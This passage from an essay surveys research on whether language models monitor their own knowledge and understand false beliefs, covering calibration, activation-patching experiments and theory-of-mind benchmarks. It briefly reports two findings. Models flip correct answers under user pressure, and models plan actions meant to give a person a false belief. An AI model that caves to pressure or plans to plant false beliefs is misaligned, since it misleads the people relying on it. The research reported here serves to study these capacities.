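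The earlier findings summarised in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) are mixed. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from ones they didn't, whereas tests by Christopher Ackerman in 2025 found only a limited ability that depended on the situation. The way researchers ask also affects the results, which differ between a scale from 0 to 20 and one from 0 to 100, partly because models tend to give round numbers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, capable models made decisions that fitted their stated probabilities well, but a model can act consistently on estimates that are wrong.

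A model's confidence can be accurate without monitoring. The model might learn that questions about obscure rivers are hard and lower its confidence on them, much as the dolphin could have learned to avoid tones of a certain pitch. That rule would help users who ask about rivers, but it wouldn't work for other subjects.

Correcting an answer is a more direct sign of sensitivity to error. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer from iron to cobalt, it removed a contradiction in its own text. A coding agent does something similar when a test fails. These are real corrections, and they are more flexible than version 2's because no engineer had to write a rule for elements.

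A change of answer after a user asks "Are you sure?" is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model changes 30% of its wrong answers when asked, but also 30% of its right ones. The changes then don't help identify which answers were wrong. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, a suggestion from a user with a doctorate caused the model to revise its answer, whether or not the first answer was correct. So a good test of self-correction must include right answers and check that the model leaves them unchanged.

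### Monitoring its own activations

The most direct recent test is *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether models can report on what is going on inside them. To measure what was going on inside a model, the researchers asked it a question such as what the capital of France is, sometimes after a false claim that it is New York. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the second run then produced text about Paris, they counted Paris as present in those activations.

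They repeated this across many layers and positions in the text. An answer's "dominance" is its share of successes. If Paris turned up in 65% of the places and New York in 20%, the difference in favour of Paris would be 0.45. This was Gemma's median difference for such facts when it had not been given a false claim. After a bare false assertion, the median fell to −0.35. It was −0.22 when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from an encyclopedia. False claims had less effect on Llama, but there too a reliable source had more effect than an unreliable one. When the researchers amplified one of the two answers inside the network, the model's final choice shifted towards it in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

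To test monitoring, they showed a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a particular answer had been in its own activations. They didn't explain what the labels meant. The model then had to label 810 other cases. Gemma and Llama got between 42% and 54% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Two further experiments make it less likely that they relied on the wording of the questions:

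- On questions where the two models' activations differed, each was better at predicting its own labels than the other's.
- When the researchers inserted the false answer into Gemma's activations and left the text unchanged, the share of cases in which it rated that answer highly dominant rose from 17% to 47%. Inserting an unrelated idea had little effect.

This is better evidence of monitoring than stated confidence is because, like Hampton's monkeys, the model must have responded to something inside itself. It also seemed to use such signals, since Llama was more likely to follow an instruction about whom to trust when both answers were strongly present. When told to trust the user, it accepted the false suggestion in 53% of these cases, compared with 39% when there was little conflict. When told to trust its own knowledge, it accepted the suggestion in 7% of these cases, compared with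 11% when there was little conflict. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require a closer study of how the network does this.

Their use of "belief" is compatible with scepticism about whether language models track truth or notice error. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the response, and say the model needn't hold it true. But a concept such as Paris isn't a proposition, so it can't be true or false. A system could accurately report that the concept of Paris is very active in its network without representing anything as correct or mistaken, as a driver can report that the oil light is on without knowing what is wrong with the engine.

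### "What do I believe?"

Even a model that monitors itself may lack the idea of a false belief. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested how 24 models handle this idea, using 13,000 questions. Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth, instead of answering "10%".

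GPT-4o acknowledged users' true beliefs 98.2% of the time, but their false ones only 64.4%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Zou thinks the models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who wasn't involved in the study, calls the failure a "premature fact check".

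The models make errors like those of three-year-olds asked about the puppet and its sweet, giving the facts when asked what someone believes. But three-year-olds make this mistake about puppets and people generally, whereas the models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person. Newer models answered correctly on about 95% of third-person false beliefs but only about 63% of first-person ones. If the models had no concept of a false belief, it would be hard to explain why they attributed one to James more reliably than to the user.

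A trained habit explains the pattern better. Developers reward models for correcting misinformation, and a user who says "I believe that" is often asking for a correction. DeepSeek R1's 14.4% also fits this explanation, because guessing between "yes" and "no" would have produced far more right answers, so something was systematically leading the model away from them. One could test this by adding an instruction to report only what the user believes and ignore the facts. If that removed most of the errors, the model would already have had the ability to report users' beliefs correctly.

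However, the good results for third persons don't establish that the models have the concept. Someone who reads that James believes the ferry leaves at 9:40 can answer whether he believes this by repeating what is on the page. The port's clerk could do it in German. A test of the concept has to require an answer that the text doesn't already contain, such as where James will be at half past nine.

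### Other people's mistakes and one's own

Newer models do quite well on such tests. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-4, the best model in a 2023 comparison, scored 12.3 points on a strict measure that required it to get every version of a question right. In a later test, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and three other models scored over 60, while people scored 87.5. Developers have since released stronger models. The tested models sometimes answered one version of a question correctly and failed another that required the same reasoning, whereas people's scores hardly varied between versions.

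Language models' success on false-belief tests may come partly from descriptions of the tests in their training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes identify the story as a classic false-belief test while working out an answer. A model that does this may still understand false beliefs, but its correct answer is weaker evidence that it does.

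Planning is harder to copy from a textbook. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models and people could choose actions that would give someone a particular belief. When the goal was a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never succeeded. To cause a false belief in this way, a planner has to work out what the other person will see and what they will wrongly conclude from it. The harbour device that announces 9:30 to fill its gangway sooner doesn't need to do this reasoning.

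Some models can therefore outperform many people on what Roskies's most demanding reading of "concept of belief" requires, but it is unclear whether they meet her least demanding one. A sceptic can say that a model has only a theory of other people's mistakes, learned from writing about them, and doesn't apply it to itself because it takes nothing to be true. A model's apologies for its errors don't refute this, because its training text is full of apologies.

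In one experiment that bears on this more directly, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told models that their memory for facts was unreliable, which gave them a reason for doubt but no evidence for a particular alternative. The true answer's lead fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama. But the irrelevant remark that New York is a city reduced it further, to 0.34 and 0.49, so a change of this size is weak evidence that the models had considered whether they might be wrong. It would also be reasonable to stay almost certain that Paris is the capital of France after hearing that one's memory is poor. A fairer test would use something the model has only one reason to accept. A tester could give a chatbot a timetable, let it plan a day on Holm, and then mention that the sheet was last winter's. If the chatbot understood the problem, it would, like version 3, stop relying on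 anything in the sheet.
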